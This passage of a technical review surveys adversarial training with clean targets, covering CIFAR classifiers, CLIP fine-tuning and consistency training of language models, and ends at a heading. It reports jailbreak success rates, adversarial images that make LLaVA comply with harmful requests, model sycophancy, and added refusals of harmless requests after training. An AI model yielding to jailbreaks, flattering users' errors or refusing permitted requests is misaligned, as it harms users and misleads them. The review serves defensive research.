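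Wei and colleagues suggest that soft labels may carry useful information about features that classes share. A feature such as wheels helps to tell cars and trucks from animals, but it also raises the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, which a hard label penalises. They measured how far a network relies on the same internal features for different classes. With hard labels, this sharing grew until the network was most robust, at epoch 108 of 200, and then declined as the network overfitted. With distillation, the sharing hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints. This is a correlation, so the loss of shared features could be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause. The teacher in their distillation formula labels the perturbed image, so a network can keep these features without a clean target.

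If a robust network supplies the label, it may matter little whether the label comes from the clean image x or the perturbed image x′. Wu and colleagues found that an attack changes a robust network's output distribution only slightly, so its predictions on the two images make similar labels. In De Palma's certified training, a robust teacher's features likewise worked about equally well from either image.

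A clean-trained network's output changes drastically under attack, so whether it labels the clean image or the perturbed one matters much more than it does for a robust network. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that mixing the true label into the teacher's prediction helped most when the teacher was clean-trained. With a robust teacher, the best mixture contained only a little of the true label.

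A direct test would use the same network's predictions on x in one run and on x′ in another, with the same mixing share and average softness. A third run could shuffle the probabilities of the wrong classes, which would keep the softness but remove the information about which classes are similar. Dong, Wu, Yu and their colleagues do not report such a comparison.

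## Clean targets in pretrained vision-language and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned to classify from the same images that adversarial training used. A pretrained model starts with abilities learned from far more data, and adversarial training can erase them. A clean target from the original model can help preserve these abilities while also guiding the output on perturbed inputs.

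### Zero-shot robustness in CLIP

CLIP's image encoder φ and text encoder ψ turn images and phrases into vectors called embeddings. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. It can therefore classify images from datasets whose labels it never trained on, which is known as zero-shot classification.

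*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that small adversarial perturbations of 2/255 reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%.

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from CLIP's weights and trains the image encoder on perturbed images for a few epochs, usually with the text encoder frozen. The results are hard to compare with those on CIFAR-10 because the perturbations are usually 1/255 to 4/255 instead of 8/255, and most of the test datasets are not used for fine-tuning. Clean accuracy therefore mostly measures how much of CLIP's original ability the model retains.

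### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, was the first to fine-tune CLIP in this way. It applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to the similarities between the perturbed image x′ and the class names:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_k))/\tau}}$$

Here t_k is the phrase for class k, y is the correct class and τ is CLIP's temperature. TeCoA's target is the text embedding of the correct class, so it uses no prediction on the clean image. It is plain adversarial training with fixed text embeddings as the last layer.

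Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in this loss. The only class names it uses are those in the fine-tuning dataset, so it can distort the embeddings of images from other classes. It also doesn't depend on the length of the image embedding, even though that length matters for other systems that use CLIP's encoder.

Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It pulls the embedding of the perturbed image towards the embedding that the original encoder φ₀ gives the clean image:

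$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The original encoder stays frozen, like the clean teachers used for image classifiers. Because x′ can be the clean image, a small loss also keeps the clean embedding close to the original. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the image's similarity to any phrase changes by at most twice the distance between the old and new embeddings, divided by the length of the longer embedding. This bound holds even for phrases that never appeared in fine-tuning.

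They fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on ImageNet with both methods and tested it with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, at 100 steps each. The first three columns of results are averages over the 13 other datasets, in per cent:

| Model and training perturbation | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
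| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 80.2 | 62.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 74.2 | 46.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 75.2 | 60.6 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 52.4 |

FARE's clean accuracy on the other datasets was about 7 points higher than TeCoA's at both training perturbation sizes. When both were trained at 2/255, FARE was 6.5 points less robust than TeCoA to perturbations of 4/255. When both were trained at 4/255, FARE was half a point more robust at that size, but nearly all of this lead comes from PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes. FARE scored 50.2% on PCAM, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the two models' averages differ by less than 0.1 points.

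FARE still offered the better trade-off on unseen datasets. FARE trained at 4/255 had higher averages in all three columns than TeCoA trained at 2/255. TeCoA was much more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it had used in training.

The clean target also helped when the encoder became part of a larger system. Schlarmann and colleagues put the fine-tuned encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest of it. LLaVA averaged 76.2 across two captioning and two question-answering tests with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE and 61.6 with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255. Under attack at 2/255, the averages were 2.3, 33.2 and 28.3, in the same order. FARE had no advantage over TeCoA against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With perturbations of 16/255, those attacks succeeded on 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder, 15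 with FARE and 14 with TeCoA.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the clean target, because FARE also drops the labels and changes the loss and the training attack. Its loss has only one term, so removing that term would leave nothing to train on. Replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences changed each average by at most half a point.

### PMG-AFT: separating the original model from the clean image

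PMG-AFT has separate terms for the original model and the clean image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, add two KL terms to the TeCoA loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PMG}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p_0(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

Here p is the prediction of the model being fine-tuned and p₀ is that of the original CLIP. The target in the α term is the original model's prediction on the perturbed image, so it comes from a clean-trained model but not from a clean input. The target in the β term is the fine-tuned model's own prediction on the clean image, as in TRADES.

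Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP on Tiny ImageNet and added the terms one at a time. These are averages over 16 datasets, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10 at 1/255:

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 46.99 | 26.96 |
| With the original model's prediction on x′ | 58.28 | 28.44 |
| With the model's own prediction on x as well | 55.72 | 32.04 |

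The original model's predictions raised clean accuracy by 11.3 points, even though they came from perturbed images. Adding the clean target then raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6, the same kind of trade-off as in TRADES and RegMix. No version used the clean target alone, so its effect without the original model's predictions is unknown.

PGD-10 overstated robustness here. Undefended CLIP scored 17.38% under PGD-10 but only 1.74% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. TeCoA fell from 26.96% to 10.33% and PMG-AFT from 31.95% to 17.91%. PMG-AFT still beat TeCoA under AutoAttack, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the term-by-term comparison with that attack, so the 3.6-point gain is less certain.

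When PMG-AFT matched internal features with a squared distance instead of matching predictions, clean accuracy fell to 38.32% and robust accuracy to 22.90%, both worse than TeCoA with no guidance. FARE also matches features with a squared distance but works well, possibly because it takes its reference features from the clean image. PMG-AFT takes them from a perturbed image, which may mislead the original model. The experiments also differ in data and training settings.

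### Did the benefit hold in later work?

Two later methods use the original model's output on the clean image. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) introduces QT-AFT, which combines FARE's feature target with detailed image captions. *AGFT* (2026) replaces the hard label in TeCoA with the original model's prediction on the clean image, softened by a temperature.

Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, compared these methods with their own, TRAG. They fine-tuned a small CLIP on ImageNet at 2/255 and tested it on ImageNet and 15 other datasets with the same two kinds of attack as Schlarmann and colleagues, but with 20 steps each:

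| Method | Training targets for the perturbed image | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 65.60 | 0.35 |
| TeCoA | Correct class | 49.20 | 26.33 |
| PMG-AFT | Correct class, original model's prediction on x′, own prediction on x | 54.08 | 31.99 |
| FARE | Original model's features on x | 57.09 | 29.34 |
| QT-AFT | Original model's features on x, captions | 56.07 | 29.86 |
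| AGFT | Original model's softened prediction on x | 56.35 | 33.60 |
| TRAG | Correct class, original model's features on x | 59.60 | 35.09 |

Every method in the table that uses the original model had higher clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA. These methods also had higher clean accuracy in most of the other tests. FARE's clean accuracy was 5.6 points higher than TeCoA's at 1/255 and 10.3 points higher at 4/255. On the largest CLIP model, however, PMG-AFT's clean accuracy was 0.3 points lower than TeCoA's.

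The lead in robustness is less certain because TeCoA may have been poorly trained. Cui, Guan and Zhang trained it for ten epochs, as in its original recipe, but *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that a later recipe with two epochs and more attack steps works better. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained both TeCoA and FARE with the later recipe, the two were almost equally robust at 2/255. In the new comparison, TeCoA also reached only 55.66% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while TRAG, which trains on the same labels, reached 71.16%. The other baselines may have been poorly trained too. For example, the appendix of *AGFT* warns that PMG-AFT's default settings may not suit ImageNet because its developers chose them on a smaller dataset.

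A controlled test by Cui, Guan and Zhang changed only the guidance term. All versions used the original model's output on the clean image as the target:

| What the loss compares | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 58.69 | 34.44 |
| Predictions | 54.81 | 34.91 |
| Features and predictions | 58.72 | 34.44 |
| Features, weighted by direction (TRAG) | 59.60 | 35.09 |

Matching features preserved 3.9 points more clean accuracy than matching predictions and cost half a point of robustness. The reason may lie in what each loss protects. Let Δ be the difference between the new embedding of x′ and the original embedding of x, both scaled to length 1. Matching features penalises Δ equally in every direction. For small changes, matching predictions with KL divergence gives approximately

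$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)\approx\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_{0,i}\,p_{0,j}\big[(s_i-s_j)^{\top}\Delta\big]^2$$

where s_i is the text embedding of class i, also scaled to length 1. The loss protects the image's relative similarity to two classes only in proportion to the product of their probabilities. If the original model gives two classes 70% and 20%, the product is 0.14. If it gives them 99% and 0.5%, the product is about 0.005. A confident prediction therefore leaves most directions almost unprotected, including those that matter for classes outside the fine-tuning dataset.

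TRAG penalises all the directions in which the text encoder's output tends to move when its input changes slightly. It measures these directions once for each ImageNet class name before training, then combines them for each image according to how well the original model matches the clean image to each name. TRAG improved on ordinary feature matching by 0.9 points in clean accuracy and 0.7 points in robustness, but the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of this gain is noise.

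Raising the weight of the TRAG term increased clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. In TRADES, a larger weight on the clean target does the opposite. The difference makes sense because TRAG's target comes from a frozen model with high clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

Keeping embeddings close to the original model's isn't enough to preserve its predictions under attack. FARE's embeddings of perturbed images were the closest to the original model's embeddings of the clean images, with an average squared distance of 0.194, compared with 0.613 for AGFT. Yet FARE kept 39.7% of the original model's correct predictions, while AGFT kept 45.0%.

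The choice of fine-tuning data also affects robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that PMG-AFT, fine-tuned on ImageNet, raised accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 from 1.14% to 39.42% on ImageNet, but only from 2.91% to 19.66% on average across four ImageNet variants with different kinds of images. AdvFLYP, the paper's method, fine-tunes on image–text pairs from the web. It scored lower on ImageNet (31.15%) but slightly higher on the variants (20.64%). Robustness can therefore remain partly specific to the training images even when the original model guides fine-tuning.

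### Consistency training for language models

Irrelevant text in a prompt can similarly change a language model's answers. The model may agree with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy) or comply with a harmful request because of added text designed to get past its refusals (a jailbreak). Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train a model to treat a prompt wrapped in such text, x′, as it treats the clean prompt x.

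Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, does this at the level of outputs. The model first answers the clean prompt with its initial weights θ₀. One epoch of fine-tuning then teaches it to give that answer y to the wrapped prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}=-\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x',y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

The target is a fixed piece of text with one correct next token at each step, so it resembles a hard label more than a soft one.

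Activation consistency training (ACT) instead compares the model's internal activations h while it reads the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x')-\mathrm{sg}\big[h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big]\big\rVert^2$$

The average covers all layers l and the tokens t that both prompts share at their end. Training on every token position made the model unstable. The stop-gradient has no effect here because the target uses the initial weights, which training doesn't change.

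Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the wrapped prompt. This raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, but copying activations at a single layer raised it only to 65%.

The main experiments covered four Gemma models and a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the results for Gemini, with separate training runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the WildJailbreak test that the model answered:

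| Training | Wrong suggestion resisted (%) | MMLU (%) | Jailbreak success on ClearHarm (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Fixed answers from an older model | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) uses the same clean answer as BCT but also pushes the model away from its current answer to the wrapped prompt.

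Gemini was already fairly resistant to sycophancy, which left little room for improvement. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT raised resistance from 67.8% to 79.5% and ACT raised it to 80.1%. MMLU accuracy also rose by one to two points.

BCT was much better than ACT at preventing jailbreaks, but it made Gemini refuse an additional quarter of the harmless requests. The exact increase is uncertain because the test has only 105 such requests, and the 95% interval for the share answered after BCT runs from 64.4% to 81.7%. On XSTest, a second test of harmless requests, the share answered fell less, from 89.5% to 77.9%. Irpan and colleagues deliberately added no training examples to discourage unnecessary refusals, and some other BCT settings led to fewer refusals but smaller safety gains. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut jailbreak success from 76.4% to 11.0% and lowered the share of WildJailbreak requests answered from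 97.1% to 89.4%.

### Fresh answers or fixed ones?

Irpan and colleagues argue that a model's own clean answers are better targets than fixed answers, which can be out of date or come from a weaker model. The sycophancy results support this, as Gemini lost 24 points on MMLU when trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo but only about one point when trained on its own.

The jailbreak results are less clear. The fixed answers in these experiments came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much closer predecessor. They protected the newer Gemini model less than BCT did, but the model answered 14 points more of the harmless requests. On Gemma 3 4B, the jailbreak success rate was 3.9% with fixed answers and 33.7% with BCT, but fixed answers led to more unnecessary refusals. MMLU accuracy after jailbreak training was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with fixed answers in all three models tested. The quality of the model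 that wrote the answers may therefore matter more than whether the answers are fresh.

Matching the activations and matching the answers also turned out to be separate effects. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT reduced sycophancy while the activations for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart. ACT brought the activations together but hardly lowered the BCT loss.

### Why the image results may not carry over

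Consistency training has no inner attack; Irpan and colleagues wrapped the prompts once, before training. They tested jailbreaks both like and unlike those in training, but did not search for the most effective one against each trained model. The 2.9% success rate is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would withstand a determined attacker than robust accuracy under AutoAttack is.

The clean targets were also unusually reliable. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model refused when clean and answered when wrapped, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. Without this filter, consistency training could make a model comply with harmful requests more consistently. TRADES and FARE use the clean output for every image, even when that output is wrong. BCT and ACT also fix their targets before training begins, so the loss can't make the targets worse,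 as it can in TRADES.

The measured side effects also differ. Unnecessary refusals are measured on harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, so a 25-point increase in them does not mean that clean accuracy fell by 25 points. MMLU accuracy is closer to clean accuracy, and it changed much less.

A bound of 8/255 limits how much an attacker can change an image, but text added to a prompt has no such bound. Added text can contain information that should change the answer, so a model trained to ignore it may learn to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues raise this possibility and note that their tests might not have detected it.

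## How far the reported gains and costs can be trusted

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more errors. Methods that match clean and adversarial outputs need especially careful testing, because the robust accuracy of an early one collapsed under stronger attacks.

### The collapse of adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet with logit pairing, against 3.9% for adversarial training without it. Their attacks had a perturbation bound of 16/255, took at most ten steps, and aimed for one particular wrong class.

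Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Raising the number of steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack made the model predict the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released.

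In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked a second released model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under ten-step PGD. This fell to 10.0% with 400 larger steps, and to 3.6% when they kept the most harmful result from 100 random starting points.

Both released models were trained to predict the true label only on clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended doing so on adversarial images too. Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained their own models with and without pairing. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under their strongest PGD attack. The perturbation bound was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets.

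| Dataset | Images with the true label | Without pairing (%) | With pairing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean and adversarial | 99.1 / 88.2 | 98.3 / 89.9 |
| MNIST | Adversarial only | 98.9 / 88.0 | 98.4 / 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean and adversarial | 73.8 / 7.3 | 70.4 / 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial only | 65.7 / 6.7 | 65.7 / 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean and adversarial | 46.3 / 9.4 | 45.2 / 13.5 |
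| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial only | 41.2 / 16.3 | 37.0 / 16.5 |

Pairing raised robust accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points when training applied the label to both clean and adversarial images, but gave no clear benefit with the label applied only to adversarial images. Each test used 1,000 images, so differences of two points or less could easily be due to chance.

### How matching logits can hide useful gradients

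The pairing term compares the network's logits on the clean image with its logits at the point where the training attack stopped. Training can reduce this term by keeping the logits steady across the whole range of permitted perturbations, which makes the network robust. It can also reduce the term by distorting the loss surface so that the attack stops early, at a point where the logits still match. The training loss can be equally low in both cases.

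Suppose the loss rises as the perturbation grows to 2/255, dips, and then climbs again until the prediction changes at 6/255. PGD with small steps climbs to the first peak and stays there, even though an adversarial example lies within the 8/255 bound. A larger step might clear the dip, and so might a starting point on its far side. If a share s of random starting points leads to an adversarial example, the chance that at least one of r starts succeeds is

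$$1-(1-s)^r$$

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding from a single start, at least one of 100 starts will succeed 63% of the time. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss from 10,000 starts for individual MNIST images and found that for some images the attack worked only from a good starting point.

The same tests undermine the robustness that Kannan and colleagues found when they paired randomly chosen clean images. Mosbach and colleagues trained such a model on MNIST without adversarial training. Its accuracy was 62.4% under the default PGD settings and 4.1% under the strongest attack. A model that only penalised large logits, also without adversarial training, fell from 70.6% to 5.0%.

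SPSA, the attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, missed most of this weakness, leaving the two MNIST models with 44.8% and 54.1% accuracy. The small advantage that Summers and Dinneen found for logit pairing under SPSA is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### The same failure in TRADES

TRADES resembles the broken models in one respect, because it also applies the true label only to clean images and controls the adversarial output through a distance. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some TRADES runs hide gradients too. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with identical settings and different random seeds. These are two of the resulting models:

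| Run | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Failed | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it should be weaker than PGD against a network whose gradients are informative. In the failed run, the attack was much stronger than PGD. The failed model also had higher clean accuracy and higher PGD accuracy than the normal model, so anyone comparing only those two figures would choose the wrong model.

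Li and colleagues counted a run as failed when its PGD-10 accuracy was at least eight points above its Square Attack accuracy. The table shows how many of ten runs failed on CIFAR-100 at each setting:

| TRADES weight β | Batch of 128 images | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, one of six runs failed at β = 1 and none failed at 3 or 6. All these runs kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training, as most papers do, all three CIFAR-100 runs at β = 1 still failed, averaging 28.80% accuracy under PGD-10 but 4.82% under AutoAttack. The usual β of 6 is therefore fairly safe. The CIFAR-100 model that Cui and colleagues list for TRADES at β = 1 also shows no sign of this failure, with 25.31% accuracy under PGD-20 and 22.24% under AutoAttack.

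The cause probably lies in the attack used for training. It maximises the divergence between the clean and adversarial outputs, and training then minimises the same divergence, so the network can learn to defeat that particular search. In the failed runs, training accuracy on adversarial images sometimes exceeded training accuracy on clean ones. Li and colleagues detected the failure with a measure of how much further the attack could go. If g is the gradient of the loss at the attack's final point x^k, then for the ℓ∞ ball

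$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\delta\in S}\,\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ g\rangle=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle x^k-x,\ g\rangle$$

The measure estimates how much the loss could still rise if it were linear beyond the point PGD has reached. It is near zero when PGD has converged, and it rose sharply when a training run failed, while PGD-10 accuracy barely moved. Li and colleagues added random noise to ten batches of images whenever the measure crossed a threshold. With the same seeds, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, and PGD-10 accuracy fell from 27.63% to 24.50%.

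Liu and Ojha's CIFAR-100 comparison shows a similar warning sign. NuAT, a fast method that also penalises differences between clean and adversarial outputs, has 27.54% accuracy under PGD-10 but 11.32% under AutoAttack.

### PGD gains and AutoAttack gains

The next table compares each method with the closest available control and gives the changes in percentage points. A dash means the paper reports no figure for that comparison. The TRADES rows come from Cui and colleagues, the MART rows from Zhou and Pei's *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, and the other rows from the papers that introduced the methods. "WRN" stands for WideResNet-34-10. The PGD attacks take 10 or 20 steps where the papers state the number.

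| Change | Setting | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight raised from 1 to 6 | CIFAR-10, WRN | −3.72 | +7.47 | +4.53 |
| | CIFAR-100, WRN | −5.87 | +5.62 | +4.63 |
| MART instead of TRADES | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.72 | +1.59 | −0.59 |
| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | −4.61 | +0.74 | +0.32 |
| Stop-gradient added to separate normalisation | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +1.16 | +0.12 | +1.34 |
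| RegMix, clean target added (AGR against AMR) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −1.35 | +0.58 | +0.13 |
| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | −2.51 | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| | CIFAR-10, WRN | −1.00 | −0.18 | +0.25 |
| LBGAT (TRADES term at 0) instead of TRADES at weight 6 | CIFAR-10, WRN | +3.30 | +0.94 | +0.22 |
| | CIFAR-100, WRN | +13.53 | +2.08 | +0.18 |
| DYNAT's hard labels instead of LBGAT's logits | CIFAR-10, WRN | +0.94 | −2.88 | −3.00 |
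| D2R, guide's KL term raised from 0 to 30 | CIFAR-10, WRN | −2.48 | +2.55 | +1.07 |
| CKTAT, agreement with own clean output added | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −3.09 | +2.57 | +1.86 |
| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | −2.44 | +1.46 | +1.26 |
| CKTAT, clean-trained teacher added | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +1.25 | +1.46 | – |
| LTD, teacher temperature raised from 1 to 5 | CIFAR-10, WRN | +1.69 | – | +0.71 |
| ADR's soft labels added to weight averaging | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.82 | – | +0.92 |
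| Al-Najjar and colleagues' clean-trained teacher instead of TRADES | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +2.24 | – | +0.30 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons that have a gain under PGD and a result under AutoAttack, the gain is smaller under AutoAttack. LBGAT's gain on CIFAR-100 shrinks to less than a tenth of its PGD value, and MART's gain on CIFAR-10 becomes a loss. The stop-gradient is the main exception, because almost all of its robust gain appears only under AutoAttack.

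Two versions of the same method can also have similar accuracy under PGD but differ more under AutoAttack. Liu, Liang and colleagues list two versions of D2R with 54.28% and 54.17% accuracy under PGD-20, and 52.80% and 51.69% under AutoAttack.

A large gap between accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack can come from PGD's loss function rather than from gradient masking. PGD normally maximises cross-entropy, but another loss can be more effective at causing misclassification. RegMix's AGR model for CIFAR-10 has 56.83% accuracy under PGD-50, 51.73% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 49.86% under AutoAttack. The Carlini–Wagner attack also uses gradients, so the choice of loss probably explains most of the gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack.

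When Cui and colleagues reran 20-step PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, LBGAT's lead over TRADES on CIFAR-100 was 2.71 points, larger than with cross-entropy. Under AutoAttack, the lead fell to 0.18 points, so changing the loss in PGD was not enough to test LBGAT's robustness reliably.

### Which differences could be chance?

A test on n images has a sampling error, because another set of images would give a slightly different accuracy. For accuracy p, its standard error is

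$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.5 points. If two models were tested on separate sets of images of that size, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.7 points. By that measure, RegMix's AutoAttack gain of 0.13 points, or 13 images, is far too small to detect.

Papers test both models on the same images, however, which allows a tighter comparison. Images that both models get right or both get wrong say nothing about which model is better. If b images are right only for the first model and c only for the second, the standard error of the difference is

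$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.32 points if only one of the two models is correct on 1,000 of the 10,000 images, and 0.20 points if there are 400 such images. A net gain of 13 images would pass the usual 5% significance test only if there were about 43 such images or fewer. Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to agree that closely.

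The choice of test images can't plausibly explain RegMix's drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. AMR misclassified 1,857 clean images and AGR misclassified 1,992, so at most 3,849 images were classified correctly by one and incorrectly by the other. Even if there were that many, the drop of 135 images would be more than two standard errors.

Pairing the images doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Waseda and colleagues trained LBGAT and AR-AT five times in each of four settings. The standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was 0.32 to 0.74 points for LBGAT and 0.19 to 0.50 for AR-AT. Averaging AR-AT's weights during training reduced its standard deviation to between 0.13 and 0.31 points.

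Across these repeated runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, AR-AT averaged 0.17 points more than LBGAT under AutoAttack (standard error 0.29), so the two methods are indistinguishable. With the WideResNet, AR-AT averaged 1.79 points less (standard error 0.27), which is almost certainly a real loss.

If runs have a standard deviation σ, the number of runs per method needed for a difference d to equal two standard errors is

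$$k=\frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 0.5 points, detecting a one-point difference takes two runs of each method, a half-point difference takes eight, and RegMix's 0.13-point difference would take about 118. Most of the AutoAttack gains in the large table are between 0.1 and 1.4 points, and most come from single runs.

### When the baselines disagree

Differences between research groups can be much larger than differences between seeds. Waseda and colleagues and Zhou and Pei tested four of the same methods with ResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent:

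| Method | CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Zhou and Pei | CIFAR-100, Waseda and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Zhou and Pei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.77 / 42.42 | 83.92 / 43.77 | 55.82 / 19.50 | 57.42 / 21.77 |
| TRADES | 81.25 / 48.54 | 82.40 / 48.72 | 54.74 / 23.60 | 55.23 / 23.91 |
| MART | 82.15 / 47.83 | 83.12 / 48.13 | 54.54 / 26.04 | 50.62 / 24.23 |
| LBGAT | 85.00 / 48.85 | 78.93 / 42.68 | 65.87 / 23.19 | 51.24 / 20.22 |

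On CIFAR-10, the two groups' results agree to within 1.4 points for every method except LBGAT, where they differ by about six points in both clean and robust accuracy, roughly 13 times the standard deviation between seeds. On CIFAR-100, their clean accuracies for LBGAT differ by 14.6 points. Since the TRADES results match closely on both datasets, the problem probably lies in how one group ran LBGAT, not in its data or attack.

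Waseda and colleagues used the official LBGAT code with its default settings and a ResNet-18 guide. Zhou and Pei do not state the guide's architecture or the training schedule, so the cause can only be inferred.

They may have used a different version of the loss. Their summary of LBGAT includes the optional TRADES term, which encourages the robust model's own clean and adversarial outputs to agree. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, that term sharply lowered clean accuracy, so it could explain much of the missing clean accuracy. It can't explain the missing robustness, because it raised AutoAttack accuracy.

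A late checkpoint could explain the low robustness but not the low clean accuracy, because clean accuracy usually rises during robust overfitting. The learning rate is another possible cause, because LBGAT's squared error can produce very large gradients. A frozen guide is a less likely cause, because it raised clean accuracy in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

The apparent benefit of CKTAT, Zhou and Pei's method, depends on which LBGAT result is the baseline. On CIFAR-10, CKTAT gains 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 9.2 points of robust accuracy over Zhou and Pei's LBGAT result. It loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy and gains 3.0 points of robust accuracy when compared with Waseda and colleagues' result.

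The reported accuracy of plain adversarial training also varies. For WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues measured 46.26% under AutoAttack, while Liu, Liang and colleagues list 51.69%. LBGAT's average of 52.56% is 6.3 points above the lower baseline and 0.9 above the higher one.

### Gains from more data and larger models

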